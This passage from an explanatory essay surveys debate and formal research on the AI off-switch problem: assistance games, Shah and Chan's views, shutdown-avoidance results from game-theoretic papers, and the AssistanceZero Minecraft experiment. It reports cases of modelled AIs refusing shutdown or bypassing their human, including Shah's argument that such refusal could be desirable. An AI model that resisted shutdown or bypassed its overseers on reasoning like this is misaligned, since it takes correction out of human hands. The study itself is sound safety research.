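Shah accepts that an AI in an assistance game might refuse to be switched off, and he thinks this can be what people should want. If a toddler in a rage wishes its parents dead, parents who care only about the toddler won't kill themselves, because that would be terrible for the toddler.

He also isn't bothered that the AI will end up pursuing a fixed goal. People distrust fixed goals because they expect to get them wrong, but this AI would work extremely hard to get its goal right. If it had a billion years to act, it could spend a thousand of them learning the answer to one yes-or-no question and use only a millionth of its time. That would be worthwhile if the answer had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of everything that followed. This is Yudkowsky's rule for when to stop learning, applied to much higher stakes, and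 it suggests that the AI would stop very late.

Both arguments assume that the builders have given the AI a correct account of how behaviour reflects wishes. The parents are right to ignore the toddler because they understand what is good for a child, but an AI that misinterprets human behaviour could study it for a thousand years and still not learn what people want. Shah says nobody knows how to write such an account. He calls assistance games "math poetry about what we want", meaning that they describe a good assistant but not how to build one.

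He was less sure than Yudkowsky that a slightly wrong account would be fatal. People give plenty of evidence that they don't want to be murdered, and he questioned whether it would be easy to build an AI that misses it. Another commenter thought it might be, if the AI learned only from what people do in pursuit of their goals, because little can be inferred from everyday behavior about how people would rank distant futures. Shah replied that a realistic AI would also learn from what people say, and they can tell it that some futures are horrible. That seems a good answer for the plainest cases, including murder. He still agreed that losing the off switch leaves less room for error.

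### Opinion inside CHAI

Lawrence Chan, then a PhD student at CHAI with Russell as one of his advisers, responded to the essay in a personal capacity. He said his view was much closer to Yudkowsky's. He was pessimistic about any method that needs explicit probabilities over everything people might want. He also thought assistance games leave very little margin for error, because a mistake in the prior or in the model of human behaviour can produce very bad results. After such a mistake, the AI stops listening to its builders when they most need it to listen. Chan wanted methods that would still work if the builders got the AI "a fair bit wrong".

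He also objected to treating CHAI as a single party to the dispute. He estimated that fewer than half of its people focused on the safety of very advanced AI. Of those, perhaps three-quarters worked on something related to learning human values, and perhaps a quarter on assistance games. On these figures, at most one in eight people at CHAI worked on assistance games, the design that the essay attributes to CHAI.

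Chan reports that in an informal survey by another student there, two-thirds of respondents agreed more with Yudkowsky than with Russell. He doesn't say how many people answered or what the student asked, so the sample could have been a handful of friends. The result is still some evidence that MIRI's side had support beyond outsiders who had misread CHAI's papers. It doesn't show which side was right, and people who agreed with Yudkowsky about shutdown may have disagreed with him about much else. Chan thought that the two camps often talked past each other and that Russell's views were more nuanced than the exchange suggests. For example, Russell had thought a lot about how an AI could stay correctable throughout its life.

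### Alexander's verdict

Alexander declines to judge between Russell and Yudkowsky, who both know far more about the subject than he does. He thinks the crux is whether the AI's model of what people want could end up wrong in a way that nobody can correct. He thinks everything Russell says makes sense if that can't happen, and everything Yudkowsky says makes sense if it can.

One reader thought Alexander had misdescribed the dispute. The reader took Russell to hold that people could still shut the AI down if the meta-rule were slightly wrong, and Yudkowsky to hold that they couldn't even if the rule were perfect. The reader is right about Yudkowsky, who says a perfect rule would produce a sovereign that still wouldn't let anyone switch it off. But if the rule were perfect, nobody would have a good reason to switch it off. The answer to Alexander's question therefore determines whether people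 would be in danger, but not whether they could switch the AI off.

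## What later models and experiments show

Russell and Yudkowsky argued from general principles, while other researchers have tested the theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues by changing its assumptions. The theorem assumes that the human is rational and knows at least as much as the robot, that asking her has no drawbacks, that the game lasts one round, and that the robot's beliefs are sound.

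### How reliable the human seems

In the original game the robot starts with a belief about U. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* adds the step in which the robot forms that belief. A human reports some of her preferences, such as which of two amounts of butter makes the better risotto. The robot estimates her tastes from these reports, then chooses whether to cook a new recipe, keep to her usual one, or ask her. The original results still hold. The robot can't gain by bypassing a human who never makes mistakes, and it asks a fallible one only if it is unsure of her tastes.

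Suppose her usual recipe is worth 0 and the robot expects the new one to be worth 1. When she compares two recipes, she misjudges each by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. A robot with no doubt about its estimate expects her to choose wrongly 24 per cent of the time. Asking is then worth 0.76, which is less than 1, so the robot cooks the new recipe without asking. If its estimate has a standard deviation of 2, the new recipe could easily be worse than the old one. Asking is then worth 1.26 under the paper's formula, so the robot asks, unless the inconvenience of asking reduces that value by more than 0.26.

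The paper also reports 1,000 simulations. In each, the robot learned from 30 error-prone preferences. A robot that kept only a single best guess, as an ordinary neural network does, never asked. The model has one round and assumes that both players know the robot's prior, which the paper describes as unlikely in practice. The model also treats every failure to ask as disabling the off switch, although a robot that cooks dinner without asking may still stop when told.

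The human can stop a good action or allow a bad one, and each kind of mistake separately affects whether the robot should ask. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows any pattern of human error and any belief about U. In the earlier example (+10 with probability 0.8, −20 with probability 0.2), acting without asking is worth 4. If the human allows the good action 90 per cent of the time and stops the bad one 70 per cent of the time, asking is worth 7.2 − 1.2 = 6. If she is more nervous and allows the good action only 60 per cent of the time, asking is worth 4.8 − 1.2 = 3.6. Because this is less than 4, the robot acts without asking, even though she would stop the bad action as often as before.

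A person can also look unreliable without making mistakes. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider someone who can't rank two options. Developers often train chatbots by making people choose the better of two answers, so she has to pick one even if she can't rank them, and she may pick the other on another day. They prove that she will look irrational to the robot. In the risotto example, if the robot thought her errors were three times as large, asking would be worth only 0.92 and it would act without her. They conclude that a robot must allow for people who have no preference either way.

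### What the human knows

A perfectly rational human can still veto the wrong thing if she lacks information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a paper from CHAI with Russell among its authors, give the example of an AI that has some code for deleting a user's files. The code suits either the old or the new version of her operating system. She knows which version she has, and the AI knows which kind of code it has. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

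| Her system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human, who can't tell old code from new, refuses on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. The average payoff is 1. If the AI instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

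If the AI could tell her which code it had, she would allow only the two good combinations, for an average payoff of 2, and the AI could always ask. Garber and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the AI can tell the human everything it has observed. Smaller improvements in information or communication can have the opposite effect. In a variant with three versions of the system, the AI asks the human less often when she is told her exact version, even though the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. In another game, letting the AI send one extra message takes it from always asking to almost never asking.

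The AI in these games bypasses the human for her own benefit, because the two are assumed to share a payoff, so this isn't the betrayal MIRI fears. But the original theorem relied on a rational human's vetoes being correct, and that assumption fails when the AI knows more than its overseer, as a very capable AI usually would. Garber and colleagues keep the other assumptions, including a single round and no penalty for asking the human, and they leave open how often such cases arise in the real world.

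### More rounds, and the price of asking

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) lengthens the game to 100 rounds. (CIRL is the older name for assistance games.) Action *a* is worth −1 each time and action *b* is worth +1, but the robot doesn't know this. It proposes *a*, and the human tells it to shut down. In a one-round game, it would lose nothing by obeying. Here it has 99 rounds left, in which *b* could earn 99 points, so it stays on, does nothing this round and proposes *b* in the next. This is a small version of MIRI's sixth option, and the robot takes it even though the human has made no mistake and it has interpreted her veto of *a* correctly.

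Freedman and Gleave fix the game by letting the human say "wait". She can then reject *a* without ending the game, and the robot can infer from an order to shut down that nothing else it could do is worth doing. This fix works only if she knows the value of everything the robot might try later and the robot believes that she does. Real people may well switch a machine off because they don't know what it will do next.

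Asking also takes up the human's time. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that is practically useless because it checks with its owner before it picks up a mug or rinses a plate. In the hotel example, asking Alice was worth only 0.5 more than booking outright, so Rob should book without asking if the interruption would lower her utility by more than that.

They do find some comfort in how their robots fail. A robot that refuses to shut down in these games usually pauses or looks for more information, and is unlikely to carry out the plan the human has just rejected. They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. But the robot's behavior is reassuring only if it believes what the human tells it. In Gleave's example, an AI is convinced that you love vanilla ice cream. If you ask for chocolate, it may decide that you have a bias against admitting your real tastes.

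### When the AI is wrong

Russell had told Alexander that an AI would become certain of a very bad goal only if its prior gave the true goal zero probability. In a short task, a much milder error can stop the human from getting what she wants. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a human and a robot take turns placing four blocks to make one of two shapes. Two blocks are already stacked. If the human wants the first shape, her only good move is to put a block at the side. If she wants the second, the side and the top are equally good places for it.

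A block at the side is therefore two-to-one evidence for the first shape. Suppose the robot starts 70 per cent sure that she wants the second. After she puts a block at the side, it is still 54 per cent sure, so it finishes the second shape. It also finishes the second shape if she puts the block on top instead, so she has no move that would get her the first shape if she wanted it.

The paper's remedy is for the robot to assume that she chooses her moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the second shape would have put the block on top to show this, so a block at the side must mean she wants the first. She can then get either shape, whatever the robot believed at the start. The game has no off switch, and the proof covers only tasks in which each goal has an action that can single it out and the right goal is among those the robot considers.

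An AI may also doubt its own reasoning. Neth points out that exact Bayesian updating is too hard to compute in general, and that any physical machine can malfunction, so a sophisticated AI shouldn't be certain that it will revise its beliefs correctly. Suppose Rob hears Alice perfectly but sees a 2 per cent chance that its own reasoning will reverse her yes or no. Learning her answer is then worth 0.98 × 40.5 − 0.02 × 0.5 = 39.68, less than the 40 Rob gets by booking at once. An AI that gives extra weight to the worst case may also avoid information, because it might be misled. Neth assumes that an AI follows explicit decision rules, and concedes that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to them.

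Programming errors are harder to guard against, because they can also affect the safeguards. Carey considers an AI that obeys every instruction for a trial period and checks how well it can predict them. If it predicts badly, it defers to the human from then on. But suppose a bug makes the AI treat a good action and a bad one as the same. If the human orders the good one in all 20 rounds of a trial, the AI records 20 correct predictions. It then starts acting for itself and chooses the bad one every time.

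### Obedience that doesn't depend on doubt

Carey concluded that the off switch shouldn't rely on the rest of the AI being free of errors. He proposed a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify, in an AI that has a slight reason to keep it. He thought researchers could probably describe such a system within CHAI's framework, but he didn't build one.

Benavoli and colleagues propose giving a shutdown order absolute priority over the task, so that the AI compares its options by obedience first and considers the task only to break ties. If obeying the order were merely worth 1,000 points, a task worth 2,000 would outweigh it. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an AI five utility functions in strict order: deference, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, having little impact and doing the task. Nayebi proves guarantees of corrigibility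 for games with many steps and hidden information.

The obedience in these designs comes from the ranking, so it needn't disappear when the AI has learned all it can. That avoids the problem of fully updated deference, but the builders must define deference correctly and get the AI to adopt the definition. Alexander's readers had raised the difficulty of defining it.

### An assistance game in Minecraft

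MIRI also doubted that anyone could use modern methods to build an AI that plays an assistance game. *AssistanceZero*, which Russell co-wrote, describes an AI built this way. The assistant can't see the plan for a house but helps a person build it in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. There are more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. Both players gain a point for each block placed or removed correctly and lose a point for each one placed or removed incorrectly.

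The team first tried PPO, a standard method that learns directly from rewards. The assistant's early guesses were mostly wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The team's own method extends AlphaZero, the program Russell had cited against Yudkowsky. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and a tree search uses these estimates to plan.

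The experiments paired the assistant with two simulated people, one that imitated human players and a more capable one that also planned ahead. For comparison, two other assistants were tested with the more capable simulated person: one that worked like autocomplete and one trained to imitate a human expert. All the houses were new to the assistants.

| Simulated person | Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
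|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitator | Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitator | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Planner | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Planner | Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Planner | Imitation of an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Planner | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. After they broke one or two misplaced blocks, it broke more of them itself. The team didn't compare it with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, because that method was hard to apply to the game. The paper outlines how developers might train language models with assistance games but leaves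 this to future work.

The result answers part of MIRI's objection. As in Yudkowsky's example of snow and staples, the Minecraft assistant's goal depends on a fact it has to discover, in this case what it should build. But its developers could define success exactly, as a match between the blocks and a plan. They also trained the network to guess plans by showing it the right answers, and nobody has a set of right answers for what people want in general.

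The experiment also didn't test whether the assistant would accept being switched off. Accepting a correction in Minecraft helps the assistant score, so it had no reason to resist. But in one attempt to make PPO work, the team rewarded the assistant only for its own building, and they warned that this could give it a reason to stop the person from building.

### Later statements by the parties

None of the parties has clearly changed position. In an interview summarised by Robert Wiblin, Max Harms of MIRI proposes training an AI to have corrigibility as its only goal, because any other goal would give it reasons to resist correction. Alexander returned to the subject in *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, an essay prompted by a dispute over Anthropic's AI model Claude. Critics had complained that safety researchers object whether or not an AI resists attempts to turn it evil. Alexander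 replied that the researchers had spent almost a decade asking for AIs that let people change the AIs' values.

*AssistanceZero* repeats Russell's view that assistance games could be the core of a solution to controlling superintelligent AI. But he and his co-authors now claim less for the original off-switch result. Garber and colleagues call its assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows "a major limitation". They also suggest further research on new reasons to avoid shutdown that may arise over many rounds, citing MIRI's article on fully updated deference among other work on the subject.
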